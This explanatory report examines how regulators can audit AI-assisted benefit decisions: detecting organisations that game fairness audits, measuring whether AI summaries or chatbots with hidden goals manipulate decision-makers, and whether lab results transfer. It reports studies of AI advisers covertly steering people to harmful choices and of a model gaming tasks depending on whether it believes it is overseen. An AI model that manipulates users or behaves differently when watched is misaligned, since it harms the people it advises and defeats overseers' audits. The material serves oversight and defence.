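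Even an honest council's sources will rarely match perfectly, because a letter might omit a document that affected the decision. The two-source method that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose allows for this. The auditor first estimates how often the sources would disagree if the organisation were honest, then flags the organisation only if there are too many mismatches to attribute to chance.

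In one simulation, a platform predicted people's incomes and favoured men. Its public side gave first names but not gender, so the auditor had to guess gender from the names, with 94.2% accuracy. The platform altered its audit answers for 32% of the women it would otherwise have rejected. The auditor detected this manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for cross-checks, and about 340 cross-checks made detection practically certain. More cross-checks left fewer queries for measuring fairness, which made the fairness estimate less precise.

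This was a very large manipulation. At 94.2% accuracy, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches in 127 cross-checks. Changing one answer in 200, as in the council's ordinary audit, would add less than one mismatch on average, which an auditor could not distinguish from chance. Cross-checking works well against an organisation that runs a different system for the regulator, but it will rarely detect a few altered answers unless the two sources otherwise match almost exactly.

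The audited organisation can distort the audit if it can tailor the second source to the auditor or influence the estimate of how often honest sources disagree. If it could supply that estimate, it could declare a rate high enough to account for its own alterations. The regulator should therefore take the figure from a census, a survey or its own research.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also judge separately whether an organisation's system is unfair and whether the organisation has misrepresented it to the auditor. Either might be true of a council without the other, and the law may need a different response to each.

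### Fairness proofs on live decisions

The most demanding defence does away with a special set of audit cases and measures fairness on the claims people really make. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use zero-knowledge proofs for this, so the auditor sees neither the model nor anyone's data. Their system has three phases:

1. **Certification.** The organisation commits to a model and proves that its parity gap is within the threshold on a set of calibration data.
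2. **Live use.** Each person signs their request and receives a signed answer. Their device sends the auditor a hash of the request and the answer together.
3. **Audit.** The organisation proves that the answers came from the committed model, that the requests match the hashes, and that the gap on these real requests is also within the threshold.

If Ms Hale's council used such a system, it could not replace awkward claims with easier ones before the audit, because the regulator would already hold the hashes. It also could not certify one model and use another for most of its claimants. But the proof of correct answers covers only a random sample of requests, so a few answers from a different model could go undetected.

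Sampling also saves time. The person making a request waits about 0.23 seconds longer. The later audit takes an average of 9.7 seconds per request for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. An earlier system, FairProof, took nearly four minutes per request for a network with only 130 parameters.

OATH works for models that produce a score, which the organisation compares with a threshold. The benefit office's model writes a summary and an official decides, so OATH's proof would not cover the decision Ms Hale received. Claimants would also need software that signs their applications, but many apply on paper or with a caseworker's help.

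Franzese and colleagues assume that everyone who makes a request is a real person who supplies truthful information, and that the organisation and the auditor do not collude. They consider collusion unlikely because the legal penalties are severe. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines audits shared among several auditors, one of whom secretly works with the platform. A cryptographic proof can show that such an auditor calculated correctly, but not that the figures it entered were the model's real answers. Having several auditors helps only if the others can recognise and discount a dishonest one. The danger seems greatest where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as in New York's bias audits.

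### Which defence suits which audit

| Defence | What it makes harder | What the regulator must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries alone | Changing many answers | The organisation can't recognise most canaries, and an honest system would repeat its answers |
| Hidden audit set | Adjusting only the audited answers | The candidate claims resemble real ones, and the canaries work |
| Private correct answers | Giving answers that are fair but wrong | The answers are accurate and secret, and the task has clear right answers |
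| Second source | Running a separate system for the regulator | Nobody has tailored the second source, and the expected mismatch rate is independent |
| Proofs on live decisions | Swapping the model or the claims | Requests are real and truthful, and the auditor is honest |

For the benefit office, comparing audit answers with real decision letters is the best place to start. It needs no cryptography, and it covers the official's decision as well as the model's output. The regulator could collect the letters from claimants without telling the council which ones it has. A hidden audit set would also be worth adding, since it costs little and keeps the council from knowing the sample in advance. The regulator should calculate the set's detection rate from its own tolerance and group sizes rather than rely on the published 37%.

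### Changes after the audit

An organisation can also answer every question truthfully and change its system afterwards. If the regulator might repeat its questions, the new system must give the same answers on the audited cases, but it can treat all other cases differently. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, as many modern models nearly are, no strategy for choosing the audit cases protects better against later changes than picking them at random.

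Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse the parity gap could then become. In the worst case, it can grow by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *B* is the number of audited cases, *s* the size of the larger group, and *N* the number of cases in which a changed answer would widen the gap. Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims, 5,000 from each group, and approves half of each. Refusing an approved claim from the disadvantaged group would widen the gap, and so would approving a refused claim from the other group, which makes *N* 5,000. After an audit of 400 claims, the gap could grow by 0.92. After an audit of 2,000, it could still grow by 0.60.

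The bound is even higher if the audit set must also give an accurate estimate of the current gap, because the regulator then can't concentrate on the cases where a later change would do the most harm.

These figures apply to a company that can change any unaudited answer. When Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on three datasets, the gap grew less than the bounds allow, because a real model can't easily change some answers without changing similar ones. A council that began refusing nearly every disabled claimant would also attract attention without an audit. But the bounds show that a certificate from a single audit is weak evidence about next month's decisions, however carefully the regulator chose its cases.

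Larger audits reduce the problem only slowly, so the regulator would do better to keep checking. It could submit a few unannounced test claims every month and compare new decision letters with the answers it received in the audit. It could also require the council to commit to the audited model and report any replacement. The regulator could then use a proof or hardware attestation of which model ran to confirm that the audited model was still deciding claims.

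## Whether the AI or an interested party manipulated the decision

A benefit office can pass every check described so far even if the summary of Ms Hale's claim pushed the official towards refusal by means other than good reasons. The push might come from the model or from someone who gains from refusals, such as a provider whose fee depends on how much the council saves.

### Manipulation and other kinds of influence

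*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies influence by how it works. *Rational persuasion* offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper counts deception as a form of manipulation but treats nudging and coercion as separate categories.

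| Influence | How it works | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives facts and reasons that the official can weigh | The summary sets out the three payments, cites the brother's letter and explains the rule on loans |
| Manipulation | Bypasses or weakens his reasoning | The summary hints that only careless officials approve claims like this one |
| Deception | Deliberately causes a false belief | The provider has set the model to hide letters that help claimants |
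| Nudging | Changes how the choices are arranged | The "refuse" button comes first, and "approve" is on a second screen |
| Coercion | Takes choices away | The software locks the "approve" button |

The wording alone doesn't always show which row applies. "Regular payments usually count as income" is a fair reason if it is true and relevant, but deceptive if someone wrote it to keep the official from thinking about loans.

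This definition requires a deliberate attempt to undermine reasoning, and reviewers may disagree about whether a model does anything deliberately. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, which is easier to check. A reviewer can look for such an objective in the model's instructions, which the decision record should include. An instruction to discourage approvals would be strong evidence. Finding no such instruction proves less, because training can also give a model a bias that nobody wrote down. The hidden-objective definition also misses open bullying, such as falsely threatening an official with disciplinary action when the official already knows that the council wants refusals.

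Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a manipulative process from a harmful outcome, and either can occur without the other. A frightened official may correctly refuse a fraudulent claim, so the manipulation wrongs him but does not harm the council. Conversely, an honest summary may persuade him to make a bad decision if the bank statements are misleading. The EU's AI Act mainly addresses outcomes. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A council could therefore comply with Article 5 even if its AI summaries routinely frightened officials into decisions.

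### Why one record cannot rule manipulation out

Suppose the council claims that the summary did not manipulate the official into refusing Ms Hale. Her file can't establish this, for the following reasons:

1. The summary manipulated him into refusing only if he would have decided differently without the manipulative part.
2. The file shows what he did after reading the summary. Nobody can observe what he would have done that morning without it.
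3. An official whom the summary steered and an official who would have refused anyway can leave identical files.
4. A reviewer who has only the file must reach the same verdict on both.

The reviewer needs to compare the decision with others that officials made without the suspected influence. This comparison is unnecessary only if the file proves that the official decided before opening the AI's summary, in which case the AI played no part in the decision.

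Asking the official why he refused probably wouldn't show the reviewer whether the summary had steered him, because he may sincerely cite the income either way. Ms Hale's lawyer can rerun the model with the payments removed, but can't test the official the same way because he remembers the case.

A file can also reveal an attempt at manipulation. If the summary contains a false threat, anyone who reads it can see the threat, which is wrong whether or not it worked. But a summary with no threats or false statements may still mislead through what it omits or emphasises. The reviewer can find omissions by reading the source documents. To judge emphasis, the reviewer needs to compare the summary with some idea of what a fair summary of the same documents would look like.

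*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) defines *D*(1) as the decision that would be made in a case with the AI's recommendation and *D*(0) as the decision that would be made without it. The recommendation influenced the decision if *D*(1) and *D*(0) differ, but only one is ever made. If researchers randomly choose which cases get a recommendation, the two groups should otherwise be alike, and any difference in their average decisions beyond chance is due to the recommendation. The experiment still doesn't reveal what the other decision would have been in any single case.

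### Google DeepMind's experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues used random assignment to measure how far a chatbot can change people's minds. They ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India, and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant rated a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or compared two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

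- A control group read cards slanted towards one side.
- A second group exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot that had a covert goal, to promote one side. Its instructions told it not to invent information or deceive.
- A third group talked to a chatbot with the same kind of goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser or invest extra bonus money. In the health studies, they could ask to see an adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

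The researchers used a language model to check each chatbot reply in the policy studies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, casting doubt on the person's surroundings, casting doubt on their perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told the chatbot to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the covert goal.

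The table gives two of the four outcomes, calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or chatbot promoted.

| Study and outcome | Slanted cards | Covert goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: gave bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
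| Finance: invested extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbots were much more effective than the cards in finance and somewhat more effective in policy. In health they often did no better, and people who talked to the chatbot that had only a covert goal were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and British or American ones.

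The two chatbot groups differed from each other much less. Only three of the 12 comparisons between them (four outcomes in each of three subjects) were statistically significant. All three showed a larger effect when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, but none was in the policy studies, where the cues more than tripled. The extra cues may still have had an effect. For changing sides on policy, the gap was about three and a half points with a margin of error of roughly six, so the true difference could be close to ten points.

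The control group limits what the experiment can establish about manipulation, because the cards it read were also one-sided. The comparison shows how much better a one-sided chatbot works than one-sided reading material, and some of the chatbot's advantage may have come from fair arguments and from answering people's questions. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy". In Google DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

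### Why counting cues cannot certify a log as harmless

A provider might offer to scan a year of summaries for manipulative cues and certify that it found almost none. This would be weak assurance, because DeepMind's results show that a low count does not imply a small effect. In the policy studies, cues became more than three times as common without a clear change in what people believed or did. The chatbot with only a covert goal changed many more minds than the cards did, although more than 90% of its replies contained no cue.

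Individual cues were no better as a guide. Akbulut and colleagues found that people changed their beliefs less often when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. No cue was significantly associated with what people did. The associations with belief may not be causal, because a chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

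The count is also uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples, but on a set of difficult examples its accuracy against human raters was only 57.3%. Experts agreed very little with either the model (0.15) or ordinary raters (−0.05), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A provider that could choose the judge, or the threshold for counting a cue, would have considerable control over the result.

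Tests on simulated users may give different rates from tests on real people. When other language models played the participants, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5% of the chatbot's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3% when it had only the covert goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The rate was 1.9% for a chatbot whose only task was to help the simulated user decide. A benefit office can't assume its own rate is that low, because its model has different instructions and a different task.

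The list of cues also does not cover the fault in Ms Hale's summary. Omitting the brother's letter is not an appeal to fear, a false promise or any of the other six cues, so the summary would get a perfect score.

A second experiment found a similar mismatch between logs and decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the question with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. A reviewer who saw only the logs might have expected a large effect on donations, but the averages did not differ significantly, at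 £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with none. The experiment doesn't rule out a moderate effect, since the figures are compatible with the AI having reduced donations by up to about £10.

Counting cues still helps find attempts at manipulation. If one summary contains a false threat, that is reason to remove it and look for others, even if no official gave in to it. But a low count can't support the claim that officials' decisions were free of manipulation.

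### Advisers with a hidden motive

The 8.8% result suggests that a covert goal may matter more than the tactics used to reach it. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly, with 233 people and 699 decisions. Each person considered three invented situations, either about money (such as choosing a fitness tracker) or about emotions (such as a conflict with a close friend). Each situation had four options, one designed to be best and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

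All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had a profile of the participant's personality. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the participant's interests. The hidden-motive adviser earned 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the best one. A third adviser had the same scoring plus a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt.

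| Change after the conversation | Neutral adviser | Hidden motive | Hidden motive and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives higher rates of harmful switching in financial decisions, 35.8% with the neutral adviser and 62.3% with the plain hidden-motive one. The figures above are more credible because they match the results section and add up to 100% when combined with the share of people who did not switch.

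The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched. A company could therefore do harm just by giving its adviser the wrong objective, and a reviewer who searched the conversations for textbook tactics might miss the cause.

The neutral adviser's results also show why the missing comparison matters. On money decisions, 28.3% of its users switched to a harmful option although it had no reason to push them there, compared with 61.4% of the hidden-motive adviser's users. Suppose a lawyer has one transcript of a client who made a harmful switch after talking to the hidden-motive adviser. Up to 46% of such clients (28.3 ÷ 61.4) might have made a harmful switch with the neutral adviser too. The hidden motive caused the switch for at least the other 54%. The lawyer can't tell from the transcript which group the client belongs to.

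Asking the client would not help much. In the money scenarios, only 13.2% of people with the hidden-motive adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% when the adviser also had the list of tactics. Others may have noticed without saying so, since Sabour and colleagues did not ask about it directly. But more than three-quarters of every group called their adviser helpful. In the lottery experiment, the more an adviser agreed with participants, the less manipulative they thought it was. People who notice manipulation may also still give in to it, so *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn people about suspicious turns in a conversation, separately measures whether people recognise the manipulation and how often they still choose the option the AI favours.

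The situations were hypothetical, and the researchers decided which option was best. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden objective can greatly influence people's choices in such a setting, but it does not estimate the effect on trained officials who handle real claims.

### Manipulation through the explanation

An interested party may be able to manipulate a decision by changing only the explanation that comes with the AI's recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a 2024 conference paper, Li and Yin altered the explanations and left the recommendations unchanged. Participants made one of four kinds of judgement, such as whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a text was toxic. Each explanation was a set of numbers showing how much each fact about the case had contributed to the AI's prediction.

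The researchers collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small model to predict how people respond to a recommendation and explanation. They then searched for explanations that still supported the AI's recommendation and would lead this model to predict the decision they wanted. They did not need access to the AI. In the reoffending task, they wanted people to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not.

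The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair than standard explanations did, and people generally did not notice anything wrong. When Li and Yin used the same technique to steer people towards correct answers, performance improved in most of the tasks.

At the benefit office, someone could leave every AI recommendation unchanged but reorder the facts in the summaries so that officials were harsher towards one group of tenants. A regulator who compared only the recommendations for different groups would miss this. To detect it, the regulator would have to compare officials' decisions for each group under the altered and the ordinary summaries.

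### Withholding the advice at random

The benefit office could run a comparison on its own live cases. The model would summarise every claim, but the office would show the official only a random half of the summaries and store the rest unseen. Everyone else would follow the usual procedure. After enough claims, the regulator would compare the decisions in the two groups.

A county court in Wisconsin has run a trial like this, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). It covered bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand a cash deposit. A formula based on age and criminal history produced risk scores and a recommendation. Court staff calculated them for every case but gave them to the judge only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned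 the numbers in order as cases arrived, so prosecutors couldn't arrange for a particular case to get the recommendation.

The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first year and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues later compared the decisions with what the formula had recommended, including in cases where the judge had not seen the recommendation. Their counts give these rates:

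| Formula's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a promise | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation made the judge more lenient when it favoured release and harsher when it favoured cash bail, and the two effects almost cancelled out overall. Agreement with the formula rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing refusal rates alone could miss an influence that works in both directions, so a benefit office should store the summaries it withholds and check whether officials agree with the model more often when they see its summaries.

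The number of claims needed depends on the size of the effect. For a comparison between two approval rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose officials approve 50% of claims when they see the summaries and 60% when they don't. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385, and a common refinement raises this slightly, so the office should plan for roughly 390 claims in each group. Smaller effects require far more claims, about 1,560 per group for a shift between 50% and 55% and about 9,800 for one between 50% and 52%.

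If the trial found approval rates of exactly 50% with the summaries and 60% without, the refusal rates would be 50% and 40%. At least 10 of every 50 refusals made with the summaries, or a fifth, would not have happened without them. Ms Hale's lawyer could cite that figure as a reason to reopen her case, but not as proof that the summary caused her refusal.

The trial would establish that the AI influenced decisions, but not that it manipulated them. An honest summary that pointed out undeclared wages would also reduce approvals, and the council would want it to. To test for manipulation, the office could add a third group of claims in which the official sees the same facts and recommendation without the suspect feature, such as the false warning about disciplinary reviews. If approvals were higher without the warning, the warning had changed decisions by frightening officials. This works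 only for a feature the regulator already suspects and can remove without altering the facts.

A random audit would show whether the influence made decisions better or worse. In Wisconsin, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation more often when it was available, but the judge did not make significantly fewer mistakes.

The groups can also affect each other. An official who has read many summaries may start to treat family payments as income even when he has no summary, which would make the influence look smaller than it is. Assigning whole teams would reduce this problem but require many more claims. The provider should not know which summaries officials will see, since it could tone those down and leave the rest alone.

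### The ethics of withholding advice

A claimant could be harmed if the official doesn't see a helpful summary or does see a harmful one. The case for a trial is strongest when nobody knows which harm is more likely. Before the Wisconsin trial, which Harvard's ethics board approved, nobody could assume that the recommendation would help. A judge who didn't see it still had the police affidavit and whatever the lawyers said about the arrested person. Likewise, a claimant whose official has no summary would get the review that every claimant got before the council bought the model.

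The case for the trial is weaker if the council has good evidence that the summaries help. If the model reliably identifies tenants who are about to lose their homes, withholding its warnings to get cleaner statistics would be wrong, and those tenants' claims should stay out of the trial. An office could also run the trial while introducing the system, when it can't give the summaries to every team at once anyway.

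Consent is harder because claimants can't easily do without housing benefit, so letting them withdraw their whole application would give them no real choice. Asking each person to join would also leave out those who refuse, who may differ from the rest. The council should at least announce the trial publicly, keep every claimant's right to appeal, have an ethics board approve the plan, and stop early if one group is clearly doing worse. It need not tell claimants which group they are in during the trial, because they might then behave differently, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect on the official.

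The office can avoid withholding anything by asking officials to record a provisional decision before they see the summary, much as participants in the DeepMind and lottery experiments gave an initial view. If Ms Hale's official had entered "approve" at 10:12 and "refuse" at 10:18, after opening the summary, her lawyer would have strong but not conclusive evidence that the summary changed his mind, since a second look at the file can also change a decision. Officials may also stick to their first answer out of pride, or enter it without thought to save time. The method takes a few minutes per claim but, unlike a random trial, preserves evidence about each person.

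### Gaming by the people being judged

Claimants can also try to manipulate the decision, as when they ask employers to label wages "birthday gift". Social choice theory, the study of rules for making collective decisions, has an exact definition of a rule that nobody can manipulate in this way. Suppose each voter ranks a set of alternatives and a rule *f* chooses one. Let *R*ᵢ be voter *i*'s true ranking, *R*′ᵢ any false one and *R*₋ᵢ the rankings that everyone else reports. The rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter, in any possible situation, prefers

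*f*(*R*′ᵢ, *R*₋ᵢ) to *f*(*R*ᵢ, *R*₋ᵢ)

when judged by the true ranking *R*ᵢ. In other words, lying never gets anyone a result they like better.

Most familiar voting rules fail this test. Suppose five panel members choose one of three grant applications, A, B or C. The application with the most first choices wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Two members put A first, two put B first, and the fifth prefers C, then B, then A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins. If the fifth member falsely ranks B first, B wins by three votes to two, and that member prefers B to A.

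Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that this problem is unavoidable in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that choose a single winner without using chance, let each voter submit any strict ranking, and allow at least three alternatives to win. Any such rule that is strategy-proof is a dictatorship, meaning it always selects one particular voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win.

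The theorem doesn't apply to a benefit office, where a claim has two possible results, grant or refuse, and the claimant's preference is not in doubt. Even in voting, simple majority rule between two alternatives is strategy-proof. The office can more usefully ask whether a claimant could gain by misreporting facts.

When a rule is simple and published, somebody can prove that certain kinds of misreporting never work. Suppose the council grants benefit whenever the income in a tenant's tax record is no more than a limit. The rule doesn't use the labels on bank transfers, so changing a label can't change the result. This proof covers every tenant and every label. It assumes that tenants can't alter their recorded income, which is false if they work for cash.

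A similar argument applies to evidence that claimants might hide. If the rule adds up payments and subtracts every documented loan, a genuine loan letter can only lower the total, so Ms Hale could never gain by leaving out her brother's letter. The council would still have to check that letters are genuine, because she could gain by forging one.

Nobody can give such a short proof for a language model that reads letters and recommends a result. The tax rule depends on one number, but the model may respond to anything in the text, including tone, spelling, the order of the facts or a sentence addressed to the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible letters of 300 tokens, so testing them all is impossible. A proof would have to rely on some regularity in the model's behaviour, such as always giving the same recommendation for letters with the same facts. Training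 does not ensure this regularity, and an ordinary model very probably lacks it.

A tester can disprove the claim that wording does not affect the AI's recommendations by finding two letters that state the same facts but reliably get different recommendations. If the tester tries a thousand pairs of letters with matching facts and finds no difference, this is evidence that gaming the AI is difficult, but a claimant may still find an untested wording that works.

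The office can limit the problem by using the model only to extract facts and then applying a published rule to them, much as VERDICT does for clinical trials. The proof would then cover the application of the rule but not the extraction of the facts.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) designs a published rule for deciding whether an AI agent may keep running. People affected by the agent contribute a special currency to support running or stopping it. The rule calculates each side's support by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each score 100 and outweigh one opponent who gives 36 units and scores 36. The paper proves several properties of the rule, including one about people's incentives to back either side. But even a proof about the rule assumes that the people who use it have formed their own views.

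The proofs depend on verified identities. An opponent who could pose as nine people giving 4 units each would raise the opposing score from 36 to 324 without giving more units. The proofs also take people's preferences as given. If the agent won supporters by manipulation, those supporters would report their new preferences honestly and the rule would count them correctly. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem for their design.

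## Why laboratory results may not hold in real decisions

Much of what researchers know about the effects of AI advice comes from volunteers who judged invented cases. A regulator who applies these results to officials deciding housing benefit claims has to assume that they have *external validity*, meaning that they hold for other people, tasks and settings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which adapts standards from fields such as medicine and psychology, recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of users, task, workplace and AI system.

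A typical experiment differs from Ms Hale's claim in the people who decide, the task, the stakes, the incentives and the version of the system. These differences can make a laboratory result too pessimistic or too optimistic, because an official might be harder to mislead than a volunteer, or much easier.

### People, tasks and stakes

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. In 20 of them, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven simulated the AI instead of using a working system.

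A housing-benefit official knows the rules, has handled thousands of claims and uses the same tool every working day. His knowledge could help him notice that the tool's summary has counted a loan as wages. But after months of accurate summaries, he could stop checking. Most of the experiments measured reliance one interaction at a time, so they can't show how reliance develops over time.

The order of events also differs. In 20 of the 22 experiments, at least some participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then had a chance to revise. Researchers like this design because they can compare the two answers to see whether the advice changed anything. Ms Hale's official opened the summary first, so his first impression of the claim came from the model. An experiment in which people answer before seeing the advice may underestimate how much a summary influences him.

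Researchers who simulate the AI can choose how often it is wrong. A volunteer who finds six mistakes in 20 cases has good reason to stay alert, but an official whose model errs once in 100 claims has much less reason to. The volunteer's success at spotting mistakes would therefore be a poor guide to the official's.

Two randomised trials of AI coding tools show that a result in one setting can fail to predict even whether AI will speed up or slow down work in another. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that programmers who used GitHub Copilot on a short, self-contained exercise finished 56% faster than those without it. In the other trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in their own software projects. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but it made them 19% slower. The people, tasks and tools all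 differed between the trials, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Coding tools have also improved greatly since, and neither figure describes current ones.

A test may also cover only part of what the office uses. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates tests of a model from tests of the whole system, including its interface. After reviewing evaluations of 39 systems, it recommends more testing in real-world contexts. The council's model could summarise every test file perfectly and still leave her brother's letter out of the summary of Ms Hale's file because a scanner missed it.

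Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to accept bad advice when getting the answer right is clearly worth the effort. People checking an email to their boss, for example, have more reason to be careful than people judging the mood of a tweet. A decision about someone's rent matters far more than either, but the official would be spending another 20 minutes reading bank statements to prevent a loss to Ms Hale rather than to himself. The experiments can't show how he would act in that situation.

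### Incentives and system versions

A volunteer in an experiment usually has no reason to prefer one answer, apart from the instructions and perhaps a small bonus for accuracy. An official deciding claims may have a daily target. His managers may criticise him when he approves a fraudulent claim but never find out when he refuses a valid one. If so, accepting a recommendation to refuse is the quickest and safest choice for him. An experiment that rewards only accuracy does not reproduce these pressures.

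Companies that test their own products also have an incentive to report good results. Many US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. When outside researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in one large health system, it scored 0.63. At a threshold that a hospital might use for alerts, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases. According to Lobentanzer, how a developer sets up an evaluation can inflate a model's apparent performance.

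Epic redesigned the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Neither the score of 0.63 nor Epic's original figures apply to these later versions. A hospital that trains the model on its own patients creates a new version, which needs a new test.

The same applies to language models, which change faster. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to use the same version throughout a trial, since an update halfway through would mix two treatments. This makes the trial more reliable, but that version may be out of service by the time anyone reads the results. For example, the experiment in which advisers with a hidden motive steered people towards harmful choices used GPT-4o. Newer models might be more persuasive, or more likely to refuse such instructions, and researchers would need a new experiment to find out.

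### Systems that respond to the setting

The model itself can also behave differently from one setting to another, contrary to the assumption so far. For example, the Alignment Forum post on why models game their tasks found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended partly on its beliefs about oversight.

That result does not show that a model would summarise benefit claims differently during an audit, but the possibility matters to anyone testing one. Suppose the council's model mentions 95% of supporting letters when its instructions refer to a fairness audit, but only 80% under its everyday instructions. A laboratory that used only the audit instructions would measure the model's behaviour in an audit accurately but overestimate how many letters it mentions in the benefit office's everyday work.

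A tester can look for this by changing only the apparent setting. The regulator could submit the same claim twice, once with instructions that mention a fairness audit and once with the council's everyday instructions. If the audit version reliably produces fuller summaries, announced audits will make the model look better than it is in everyday use. The regulator should also vary details that seem irrelevant, since nobody knows beforehand which ones will affect the model's output.

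### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam offers a rare chance to compare a model's bias in testing with its bias in live use. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. A flag did not by itself reject anyone, but investigators could demand bank statements, call applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and deliberately left out sex, nationality and age.

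The city judged fairness by the *false positive share*:

false positive share = applicants wrongly flagged in a group ÷ all applicants in that group

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city corrected this by changing the weight of each past case in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. Among sound applications, it did the reverse.

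| Who chose the applications to investigate | Nationality: wrongly flagged more often | Sex: wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch applicants | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Neither | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women |

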